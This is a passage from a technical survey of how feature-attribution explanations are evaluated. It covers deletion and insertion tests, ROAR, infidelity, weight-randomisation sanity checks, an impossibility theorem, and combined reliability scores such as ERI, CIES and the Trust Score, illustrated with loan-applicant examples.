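A faithful explanation can also be unstable, as the gradient was for the model that takes the larger of two indicators. Useful advice sometimes has to change abruptly too. Suppose a bank offers small loans of up to 5,000 euros and standard loans from 15,000 euros, and refuses everything in between. The nearest approved amount is 5,000 euros for someone who asked for 9,900, but 15,000 for someone who asked for 10,100. An attribution whose sign shows whether to ask for more or less must therefore switch sign at 10,000. If it changes continuously, it passes through zero there and gives applicants near 10,000 euros almost no guidance.

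*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes a general proof by Fokkema and colleagues that continuous attribution methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can fail as advice on how to change an input where the best direction of change switches.

*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) proposes measuring stability across inputs that produce similar outputs, rather than inputs with similar values. But a model can give two applicants the same output for different reasons, as in the larger-of-two example, so faithfulness has to be tested separately. There are several ways to do this.

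### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test removes features in the explanation's order of importance, replacing each with a neutral value, and records the model's output after each step. If that order is right, the output should fall quickly, so the area under the output curve should be small. An insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the most important features first, so a large area is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area.

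In the first Shapley example, the risk of default was 20% with neither feature known, 30% with low savings alone, 40% with a short credit history alone and 80% with both.

| Order | Deletion | Area | Insertion | Area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history first | 80, 30, 20 | 40 | 20, 40, 80 | 45 | +5 |
| Savings first | 80, 40, 20 | 45 | 20, 30, 80 | 40 | −5 |

Ranking credit history first, as the Shapley values do, scores better on the test. The test uses only the order of the features, so attributions of 25 and 35 score the same as 1 and 1,000. Two related measures use a single step. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the top features are removed (50 points for credit history), and sufficiency is the drop when only they remain (40 points).

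The main objection is that a half-deleted input may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output may fall even if the deleted features were unimportant. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also cites a study in which the choice of neutral value changed the ranking of six methods.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using a network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there. The original network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

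One reply is to use gentler replacements, such as patches from a blurred copy of the image. Hooker and colleagues chose to retrain.

### Removing features and retraining

Their method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), calculates attributions for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. It then trains new networks from scratch on the altered images and measures the networks' accuracy. The researchers repeated this for several percentages of removed pixels, training five networks for each. If an explanation is good, removing the pixels it ranks highest should reduce accuracy faster than removing pixels ranked at random.

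Gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings. Neither did guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad did worse than the single explanations it averages, although Yeh and colleagues had found that it made explanations more stable and lowered their infidelity. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than random rankings.

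ROAR retrains the model after removing pixels, so it tests a different model from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues respond that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been unimportant or redundant, and removing more pixels should eventually show which.

This reply is only partly convincing. In the example with two identical credit bureau records, the bank's model uses only bureau 1, so a correct explanation names bureau 1. But a model retrained without bureau 1 would switch to bureau 2 and be just as accurate, so ROAR would give the correct explanation no credit at that step.

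The artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues use to defend ROAR has a similar problem. Only four of its 16 features carry information about the label. Removing the other 12 first quickly lowers accuracy if the model isn't retrained, but has no effect under ROAR, and they count this difference in ROAR's favour. However, all 16 features share a source of noise, and a least-squares model uses the 12 to cancel it, so the original model did rely on them. ROAR is better at showing which features carry information about the label than which ones a particular model used.

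An explanation that never changes can even get a better ROAR score than a correct one. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two yes-or-no features and a label that always equals the first. One explanation method correctly reports which feature a model treats as important, and half the time this is the second. Removing the second feature leaves the label perfectly predictable from the first. Another method always names the first feature, whatever the model, so removing the feature it names always removes all the useful information, and this method scores better.

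They found signs of the same problem in practice. Blurring a heatmap cannot add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because using a blurred map means removing whole patches of the image. On photographs of birds, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when one random block of the same size was removed. The bias also appeared in ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such side effects. A fairer control would be a random map as blurry as the one being tested.

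### Infidelity

Infidelity tests the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. If $I$ is a random change subtracted from the input and $\phi$ is the list of attributions, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I \cdot \phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

In the credit score example, the score gains 2 points for every 1,000 euros of income, so lowering income by 3,000 euros lowers the score by 6. A slope of 2 implies a drop of $3 \times 2 = 6$, so the error is zero. The SHAP value for an applicant who earned 10,000 euros less than average was −20. Used in the same way, it would imply a change of $3 \times (-20) = -60$, which is a large error even though the SHAP value is exact.

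Infidelity therefore depends on which changes are tested, and small random changes favour explanations that report slopes. The best response is to match the test to the explanation. For SHAP, that means moving this applicant's income to the average, which would show a difference of 20 points, exactly what SHAP reported. Used this way, infidelity is a reasonable check on one kind of explanation but is less useful for comparing different kinds.

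### Planted answers

Researchers can also build a task so that they know what the model has to use. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) placed two small photographs side by side in random order, one from a group that included espressos and bananas and the other from a group that included baboons and payphones. The correct label was always the object from the first group. For an espresso next to a baboon, a faithful heatmap should highlight the espresso, and the heatmaps from gradients and guided backpropagation both did.

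With such tests, the model may not have learned the rule planted in the data. Yona and Greenfeld reply that a model must attend to the right object to be highly accurate on their tasks. Their argument is persuasive for a simpler task with digits and shapes, where accuracy was 99%, but less so for the photographs, where it was about 77%. The planted answer is also coarse, because it identifies the espresso but not the part of the cup the model relied on. A method that works on these tasks may still fail on ordinary photographs.

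### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues designed a test that the constant program cannot pass. They made a heatmap to explain a trained network's prediction, then replaced the network's weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and made a new heatmap at each stage. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't depend on what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network.

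Gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps stayed nearly the same however many layers were random. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. A bird was still recognisable in their heatmaps after several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and the rank correlation fell to about zero when signs were included.

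Later researchers agreed that an explanation must depend on the model, but disputed what the results showed. Sundararajan and Taly objected that integrated gradients appeared to fail because the signs of its attributions were ignored. Yona and Greenfeld blamed the choice of task. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so even a random network may respond mostly to the digit, and a correct explanation would then highlight the digit for both random and trained networks. Guided backpropagation passed on tasks they designed so that correct explanations of the two networks would differ.

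Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. The first is that the test rewards noisy methods such as plain gradients, because two unrelated noisy heatmaps have almost no structural similarity and so score extremely well.

The second is that a network with random upper layers keeps some of its original behaviour. If its lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, neither does the whole network, so a faithful heatmap should leave the patch dark both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the chance that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution under random weights is at most about 3%. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so randomising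 one layer may barely change the output, in which case the explanation shouldn't change much either.

Guided backpropagation did worse than gradients on the randomisation test but clearly better when Binder and colleagues covered important regions with blurred patches. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass.

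Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version averages each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the input before the explanations are compared. This made gradient methods look worse, as expected from the first objection, but the largest gap between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Noise therefore seems to account for a small part of the original differences.

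Their other version randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, using the entropy $\xi$ of its values:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{after}) - \xi(\text{before})}{\xi(\text{before})}.$$

An edge detector scores zero because its output doesn't change when the network is randomized. The measure avoids rewarding two heatmaps merely for being different, but it assumes that a faithful explanation of a random network should be more complex than one of the trained network.

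Binder and colleagues seem right to treat the test as pass-or-fail. It detects methods that ignore the model, which no stability measure can do, but a method that returned new random noise every time would also pass.

### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

The tests so far apply to individual explanations or methods. Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether a whole family of methods can be used to answer the common question of what would happen to the output if one feature changed by a moderate amount. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

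The theorem also needs two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range of changes in question. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave one way within that range and follow different straight lines outside it. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this second condition.

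Suppose two models score applicants on income alone, and both give 60 points to an applicant who earns 30,000 euros and 40 points to the baseline, someone who earns 50,000. Completeness then forces the attribution to be +20 in both models. In the first model, the score rises to 65 at an income of 35,000 and then falls. In the second, it falls steadily from 30,000 onwards. A small raise would therefore increase the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second, although the attribution is the same. With several features, linearity lets the same argument apply to each one.

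Now suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has. Sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case rates at which they correctly recognise the two behaviours. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than tossing a coin. A positive attribution doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature will raise the output, and a zero attribution doesn't guarantee that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that drew the second conclusion. It treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on the trial's overall survival result.

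Two results from Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the problem is not limited to worst-case models. They proved that for one very simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time on average. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were near chance on images.

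The theorem rules out a common use of SHAP values, which is to predict the effect of a change. It doesn't make the values false, since they compare an applicant with the background data.

It also leaves several possibilities open. Gradients answer the question correctly for small enough changes, and a linear model poses no difficulty. The most useful alternative is to run the model on the changed input. Suppose the output can never change by more than $L$ times the change in the input. To find out whether increasing a feature by up to $\delta$ can move the output from zero to at least $\varepsilon$, one can try $n$ random values. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects an effect with probability at least

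$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five tries give 92% reliability. For ten features that may act together, similar reliability takes roughly 20,000 tries. A bank that wants to know whether an extra 1,000 euros of income would help Alice needs only one run and no attribution method.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

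*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, September 2026) proposed another test. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, the explanation should be enough to reproduce the model's predictions. The test automates simulatability studies, in which people try to predict a model's behaviour from its explanations.

The test turns an explanation into one curve $c_j$ per feature, reads each curve at a new person's value and adds the results:

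$$g(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j c_j(x_j).$$

Only the constant $\alpha_0$ is fitted, so a learning algorithm can't make up for a poor explanation. The score is $R^2$, the share of variation in the model's predictions that $g$ reproduces on new data.

Partial dependence plots (PDP) already consist of such curves. Each shows the model's average prediction as one feature changes and the others keep the values they have in the data. For SHAP and LIME, Selbæk and Hammer group people with similar values of a feature and average their attributions. Adding up one person's SHAP values would be pointless, since the sum matches the model's output by definition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise criticizes using completeness as a test, because complete methods pass it automatically.

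The test can also distinguish a poor explanation from a model that no additive explanation could describe. Suppose savings $s$ and credit history $h$ are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the model computes $s + sh$. The best additive summary is $s$, because $sh$ averages to zero when either feature is held fixed. This summary accounts for half the variance, so the best possible score is 0.5, and an explanation that scores 0.2 is poor. If the model computed only $sh$, the best possible score would be zero, and a low score would be due to the model rather than the explanation.

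Selbæk and Hammer proved that when features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives this best additive summary, so its score is a ceiling for the others. The proof doesn't hold for correlated features, and on 13 real datasets, 48% of other methods' scores were above the ceiling. The distinction is therefore unreliable on most tabular data, although it is clear in theory. Fitting an additive model directly to the black box's predictions might provide a better ceiling for such data.

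On the real datasets, SHAP scored 0.798 on average, PDP 0.702 and LIME 0.540. Rescaling LIME's curves raised its score to 0.762, which means much of its error came from underestimating the size of the effects. When the features were independent, SHAP was slightly worse than PDP, as the theory predicts. These scores measure averages over many people, so they can't show whether Alice's explanation was right.

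Selbæk and Hammer compared their score with five older metrics by using each to rank the four explanation methods on the same model and data. They also shuffled the values along each curve, which destroys its meaning but keeps the sizes of the effects, and checked whether each metric gave the original a better score.

| Metric | Average rank correlation with the new score | Preferred the original to the shuffled version |
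|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.45 | 99.8% |
| Infidelity | 0.43 | 34.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.04 | 95.6% |
| Sparseness | 0.01 | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 0.00 | 28.3% |

Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features with average values and checks whether the output changes in line with their attributions. It detected damaged explanations about as well as the new score, which ranked the original above the shuffled version 99.5% of the time. Infidelity usually ranked the shuffled version higher. Selbæk and Hammer say this is because infidelity responds mostly to the sizes of attributions, though the mismatch between contributions and small random changes may also be part of the reason. Sparseness and complexity measure only how concentrated the attributions are.

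Max-sensitivity is the only stability measure in the table. Its correlation of 0.04 means that the more stable methods were not noticeably more faithful. It still scored the shuffled curves as worse, probably because shuffling makes them jagged, so that a small change in income produces a large change in the explanation. If Selbæk and Hammer had flattened the curves instead, max-sensitivity would have scored the damaged version as better, because a flat curve never changes.

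## Scores that combine several tests of reliability

A bank that ran every test described so far would have a long table of results for each explanation method. Managers and regulators may want a single score instead, and several proposals from 2026 combine the results into one. Each needs a common scale for different kinds of change and a rule for scoring a method that passes one test and fails another.

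### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, begin with four axioms:

- A small change to the input should change the explanation by at most a fixed multiple of its size.
- As one feature becomes a copy of another, the explanation should approach the one the method gives after merging them.
- As changes to the model shrink, the reliability score should approach 1.
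- If the data shift slightly, the average explanation should shift only slightly.

The axiom about models, as formally written, restricts the score and not the explanation method, so no method can violate it.

The Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) is based on drift, the average distance between an explanation $E(x)$ and the explanation after some change $\tau$:

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\bigl[d\bigl(E(x), E(\tau(x))\bigr)\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)}.$$

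A drift of 0 gives a score of 1, and a drift of 1 gives 0.50. The index has five components, one for each kind of change.

| Component | What changes |
|---|---|
| ERI-S | Random noise alters the input |
| ERI-R | One feature gradually becomes a copy of another |
| ERI-M | The model moves to another stage of training or another seed |
| ERI-D | The data shift, and the score compares the average explanations |
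| ERI-T | Time passes, and the score compares successive inputs in a sequence |

Some of these components penalize correct explanations. ERI-T penalizes differences between the explanations for successive inputs, but if a phone's sensors show that someone has stopped walking and sat down, the explanation ought to change. ERI-D compares averages, so it can miss large changes that cancel out. If income's attribution rises by 20 points for half the applicants and falls by 20 for the rest, the average stays the same.

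ERI-R can favor methods that count the same information twice. Its main definition merges two features by deleting one attribution instead of adding it to the other. In the example of the two identical credit bureau records, the conditional rule gave each record 0.25. Deleting one leaves 0.25, while a single merged record would get 0.5, so the method has a drift of 0.25. A method that gave each record the full 0.5 would have no drift. Mutual information, a general measure of how much one variable reveals about another, also counts duplicates twice. Sengupta and colleagues prove that it violates their redundancy axiom, yet they give it a perfect redundancy score.

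### The benchmark and its numbers

The accompanying benchmark, ERI-Bench, uses EEG recordings of brain activity, phone-sensor data on people's movements, and Norwegian electricity demand. It compares integrated gradients, a version of SHAP for neural networks, DeepLIFT and several other methods over ten random seeds. The results cover every component except ERI-D. This table shows some of the values the paper labels as drift, and larger values should mean lower reliability.

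| Method | EEG: noise | EEG: time | Electricity: time | Movement: model updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.9968 | 0.0236 | 0.9486 | 0.3227 |
| SHAP | 0.9488 | 0.0121 | 0.8752 | −0.2885 |
| Random attributions | 7.0658 | 0.0042 | 0.0061 | 0.4313 |
| MCIR | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Mutual information | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | not reported |

The last column probably contains similarities, where larger means more reliable. An appendix defines ERI-M as a cosine similarity, which can be negative, and the column's −0.2885 can't be a drift because distances are never negative.

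The other columns also mix up drifts and reliability scores. For integrated gradients on EEG, an appendix gives a noise reliability of about 0.997, which matches the supposed drift of 0.9968. If 0.9968 were a drift, the score would be 0.50. The main text treats the 0.0236 for time as a drift and converts it to a reliability of 0.9769. But for electricity, the appendix reports a temporal reliability of 0.95 to 0.97, which fits 0.9486 only if that number is already a score. The paper also calls both MCIR and mutual information almost perfectly reliable, although the table lists all zeros for one and all ones for the other.

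If the time columns contain drifts, random attributions are more reliable over time than SHAP (0.996 against 0.988 on EEG, and 0.994 against 0.53 on electricity). If the columns contain scores, random attributions have a reliability near zero, as they should, but integrated gradients scores only 0.02 on EEG, and the paper's claim that its explanations follow brain activity smoothly is wrong. Readers can't tell which methods did well without the underlying results.

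A smaller experiment has clearer numbers. It compares reliability over time with how well each explanation's top features predict the outcome.

| Explanation | Temporal reliability | $R^2$ from its top features |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every input | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average attributions | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Based only on the label | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.21 | 0.87 |

The constant explanation gets a perfect score, as it would on any pure stability measure. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Their table supports the claim that reliability is not sufficient, but it contradicts the claim that reliability is necessary, since the least reliable explanation was the most useful.

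Their best evidence for a link comes from simulated data with known causes. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were the most stable under noise and the best at identifying the causal features, while random scores came last on both measures. All seven methods ranked in the same order on both. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a toy problem, and the experiment in the table suggests the opposite.

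### Who designed MCIR

The Mutual Correlation Impact Ratio (MCIR) performs best in the paper. Sengupta and colleagues devised it themselves, in what an appendix calls their "prior work". All five researchers were also part of the larger team that wrote *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues, 2026), which develops a related family of measures. Researchers can properly design both a method and its test, but the test then needs to be one that the method could fail.

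According to a footnote, MCIR's drift is zero "by construction", so those zeros are not experimental findings. Sengupta and colleagues reply that the high scores reflect a match between MCIR's design and the index's criteria, not preferential treatment. They also say that MCIR, unlike a constant explanation, depends on the input and the model. That is hard to reconcile with a drift of exactly zero from one hour of electricity demand to the next, which means that MCIR gives the features the same relative importance every hour.

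MCIR also handles duplicates badly. Let $a_i$ be the information about the output that feature $i$ adds beyond the features most correlated with it, and $b_i$ the information that all of these features carry together. The score is then

$$\mathrm{MCIR}_i = \frac{a_i}{a_i + b_i}.$$

Each of the two credit bureau records adds nothing once the other is known, so both score zero, even though the bank's model uses nothing else. Sengupta and colleagues present this as a way to avoid giving inputs undeserved importance, but a refused applicant's explanation would omit the only reason for the refusal.

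### Changing the units changes the score

The formula $1/(1+\Delta)$ gives a score of 0.50 when the drift is 1, but with Euclidean distance the size of the drift depends on the units. Suppose a model outputs percentages and its explanations have a drift of 1. If the bank reports probabilities instead, every attribution is 100 times smaller, so the drift falls to 0.01 and the score rises to 0.99, although neither the model nor the explanations have become more stable.

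Sengupta and colleagues say the benchmark avoids this by using distances based on cosine similarity, which ignore overall size. However, cosine distance never exceeds 2, and their tables contain drifts of 3.9, 7.1 and 32.6, so at least some results must use another measure. Cosine distance also raises the lowest possible score to 0.33, which is the score for a complete reversal. Two completely unrelated explanations score 0.50, so a reader who takes 0 as the bottom of the scale will judge the explanations too generously.

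In a separate check, the order of the methods hardly changed when the scores were recomputed with three distances, including Euclidean and cosine (rank correlations of at least 0.92). A stable order helps someone comparing methods on one model, but not a regulator who wants to require a score of, say, 0.9 from every bank.

Several appendices also use $1-\Delta$ in place of $1/(1+\Delta)$. A drift of 1 then scores 0 instead of 0.50, so readers need to know which formula produced a score before comparing it with another.

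### The Credibility Index

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, solve the problem of units by dividing the change in an explanation by the explanation's own size. Their Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES) is

$$\mathrm{CIES}(x) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x'_k)|}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right),$$

where $\phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$ and the $x'_k$ are $K$ noisy copies of the input. The weight $w_j$ is proportional to 1 divided by the feature's rank, so the top feature counts twice as much as the second and three times as much as the third. The idea is that a business cares most about its main reasons.

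They tested the index on customer churn, German Credit and employee resignations, with four kinds of tree-based model and noise of 3%. They used exact SHAP values, so sampling noise can't explain the results. Average scores ranged from 0.700 to 0.973, and random forests were usually the most stable.

SMOTE is a technique that adds artificial records of the rarer outcome to the training data. On the resignation data, it raised the random forest's F1 score from 0.172 to 0.333 but lowered its CIES from 0.936 to 0.772. It also lowered the CIES of LightGBM, a gradient boosting program, from 0.936 to 0.700. A company that tuned its model only for predictive performance would miss these drops in CIES.

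Văduva and colleagues also claim that rank weighting has "statistically superior discriminative power" over equal weights. Their test shows only that the two versions give different scores for the same inputs, which would be true even if one version just added 0.02 to the other's scores. Rank weighting gave higher scores in all 24 configurations, but equal weights gave a larger gap between the most and least stable models on every dataset, with and without SMOTE. On the original resignation data, for instance, the gap was 0.28 with equal weights and 0.15 with rank weights. A larger gap isn't necessarily more accurate, but the claim would lead one to expect a larger gap with rank weights.

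The noise may also be less realistic than it sounds. The software rescales the features before adding noise in proportion to their values. If the rescaling sets each feature's average to zero, as is common, the noise is 3% of the distance from the average. When the average income is 40,000 euros, someone earning 41,000 gets noise of about 30 euros instead of 1,230. Categorical features don't change, and they make up 13 of the 20 features in German Credit, where the scores were highest.

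CIES can be too low for people whose attributions are all small. If a model's output for someone is almost the same as the average, there is little to explain, and tiny changes can reduce the score to zero.

It can also be too lenient when the main reason changes. In the earlier loan example, two nearly tied features swapped places between runs A and B, while run C kept A's order but had a larger top attribution. Treating B and C as explanations of slightly altered inputs gives these scores:

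| Score | A and B: main reason changes | A and C: order stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| ERI, output as a probability | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| ERI, output as a percentage | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| CIES | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Robustness part of the Trust Score | 1.00 | 0.99 |

By every score, the new main reason is the smaller change. Văduva and colleagues mark CIES values above 0.8 as highly credible, so B would pass and C would fail. Yet their motivating example for the index is a customer whose most important feature switches under slight noise. Rank weighting doesn't detect such a switch when two features are nearly tied, because the score still measures how far the attributions moved.

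### The Trust Score

None of these indices tests faithfulness. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose a Trust Score that does try to include it:

$$T(x) = \alpha R(x) + \beta F(x), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1.$$

The robustness score $R$ is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanation and its versions for noisy inputs. This divergence compares how two explanations share out importance among the features, and is 0 if the shares are identical. The fidelity score $F$ is an average over several values of $k$ of

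$$F_k(x) = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)| + \epsilon},$$

where $x_{\setminus k}$ is the input after average values replace its top $k$ features. Both parts have a weight of one half by default.

The fidelity formula is backwards. Ralinirina and colleagues describe a value near 1 as a sign that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction, but the formula gives 1 when removing them changes nothing. In the first Shapley example, the predicted risk of default is 80%, and it falls to 30% without the credit history and to 40% without savings. An explanation whose top feature is credit history gets a fidelity of $1 - 50/80 = 0.375$. One whose top feature is savings gets 0.5, and one whose top feature is something the model ignores gets a perfect 1.

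Ralinirina and colleagues audited explanations of malnutrition predictions for regions of Madagascar, using 253 records with 83 features. For a neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the output by about 2% on average, compared with 16% for SHAP's. They count a smaller change as higher fidelity ($F$), and take LIME's high fidelity as evidence that its top features are "genuinely important". LIME also gets the better Trust Score, 0.812 against 0.729. Replacing $F$ with $1-F$ in the score reverses the order, with about 0.47 for SHAP and 0.43 for LIME.

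The formula may also explain a result that they attribute to overfitting. For XGBoost, another gradient boosting program, fidelity was about 0.620 whether they removed three features or 82. They conclude that the metric can no longer distinguish good explanations from bad ones. But the numbers also fit a more favourable reading, that the top three features account for the entire 38% change and the other 79 add nothing.

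The robustness part has a different flaw. SHAP sometimes gave every feature an attribution of zero for XGBoost, which left the divergence undefined. Ralinirina and colleagues made it computable by adding a tiny constant to each attribution. An all-zero explanation then counts as giving every feature equal importance, so two all-zero explanations match perfectly. XGBoost with SHAP had the highest robustness in the study, 0.978, even though some of its explanations were all zeros.

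A model can have near-perfect accuracy and still produce useless explanations, as the blank explanations show. Someone had to read the explanations to discover this, because blank ones scored well on the Trust Score. The audit covered only 30 cases, and the reported 95% intervals come from ten bootstrap resamples, so small differences between scores mean little.

### Comparing people with the same label

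Rationale stability, another idea from 2026, compares the SHAP values of different inputs that have the same label. One could, for example, average the cosine similarity over all pairs of refused applicants:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\bigl(\phi(x_i), \phi(x_j)\bigr).$$

Suppose a bank refuses one applicant only because of low savings and another only because of a short credit history. Their SHAP values might be (40, 0) and (0, 40), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Both explanations are correct, but they would count as unstable under this score, while a model that refused everyone because of their postcode would get a perfect score.

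Black and colleagues found that the top features for different people under the same model overlapped by only 20% on German Credit, so low similarity may be normal. Comparing explanations within labels is better suited to describing a model than to grading its explanations. For example, if the explanations for refusals suddenly became more similar after an update, the bank might find that the new model relies on a single feature.

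### When a single number helps

A combined score is most useful for choosing between options that are otherwise about equally good. Sengupta and colleagues use ERI-M to choose among saved stages of a model's training. In ten training runs on simulated electricity data, it picked the stage with the lowest prediction error six times (the text gives seven, but the table shows six). In the other four, they report that the chosen stage had an error at most 1–2% higher and noticeably steadier explanations. This use is sensible because the units, data and explanation method stay the same, and prediction error guards against choosing a useless model.

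The same conditions make a score useful for monitoring. If a bank's CIES falls from 0.95 to 0.80 after an update, with the same noise and the same set of applications, something has changed that is worth investigating, even if the bank doesn't know whether 0.80 is good in absolute terms.

An average across tests can hide a failure on one of them. In the small experiment above, gradient × input scores 0.88 for noise, 0.85 for redundancy and 0.21 for time, but the average of 0.64 does not show which test went badly. Sengupta and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest component, here 0.21, next to the average.

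Scores are also averaged across people. LightGBM's average CIES on the resignation data is 0.700, but individual scores range from 0 to 0.89. The average may be enough for a manager choosing a model, but an employee with a score of 0 has an explanation that changes greatly under slight noise. Văduva and colleagues therefore report the minimum and quartiles as well.

Combining stability with faithfulness is riskier than combining several kinds of stability, because a high score on one can offset a low score on the other. Even with a corrected fidelity formula, a Trust Score of 0.5 could mean a perfectly stable explanation that has nothing to do with the model, or a faithful one that changes completely under slight noise. Averaging over nearby inputs might help stabilize the faithful explanation, but it would not make the stable one faithful. A bank should set a separate minimum for faithfulness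 and use stability only to choose among the methods that meet it.

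## Benchmarks, and whether the metrics themselves are reliable

A bank with a small technical team will probably adopt whichever explanation method ranked first in a published comparison rather than test a dozen itself. How far it can rely on that ranking depends on whether the methods would rank in the same order on its own model and data, and on whether the metrics used for the ranking give consistent results.

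### Toolkits and large benchmarks

Quantus is a software library for scoring explanations. It accepts attributions from any method. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) count 27 metrics in the library, including nine for faithfulness, four for stability and six for whether a heatmap falls on the right part of a picture. Many of the metrics were designed for images. To run one of them on tabular data, Pereira and colleagues had to present each record as a picture with one pixel per feature.

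OpenXAI, released in 2022, supplies datasets and trained models along with the metrics, so that researchers can compare methods under the same conditions. For logistic regression, it treats the model's coefficients as the correct explanation, which favours methods that report slopes. In the earlier credit score example, a method that correctly reported contributions would, by this standard, rank the two features in the wrong order.

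In 2024, Klein and colleagues published LATEC, a benchmark that covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics. It also varies the type of model and input, for a total of 7,560 combinations. Klein and colleagues found that metrics often conflict, so a study that uses only a few can rank the methods unreliably.

### Three methods on tabular data

In May 2026, Pereira and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation (the one-feature-at-a-time kind of occlusion described earlier) on 32 datasets. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient boosting model on each dataset, and grouped the results into ten bands by the models' F1 scores. The table shows the lowest and highest band averages for records that all three models classified correctly.

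| Metric | Better if | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | Higher | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity | Lower | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity | Lower | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
| Max-sensitivity | Lower | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.34 to 3.08 | 0.70 to 5.89 |

Pereira and colleagues conclude that LIME is the most stable method but not very faithful. Its lead in stability is less clear, because feature ablation had a lower average sensitivity in five of the ten bands. LIME did better in the worst case, because feature ablation's sensitivity was occasionally very large, up to 72.6 for records that the models got wrong.

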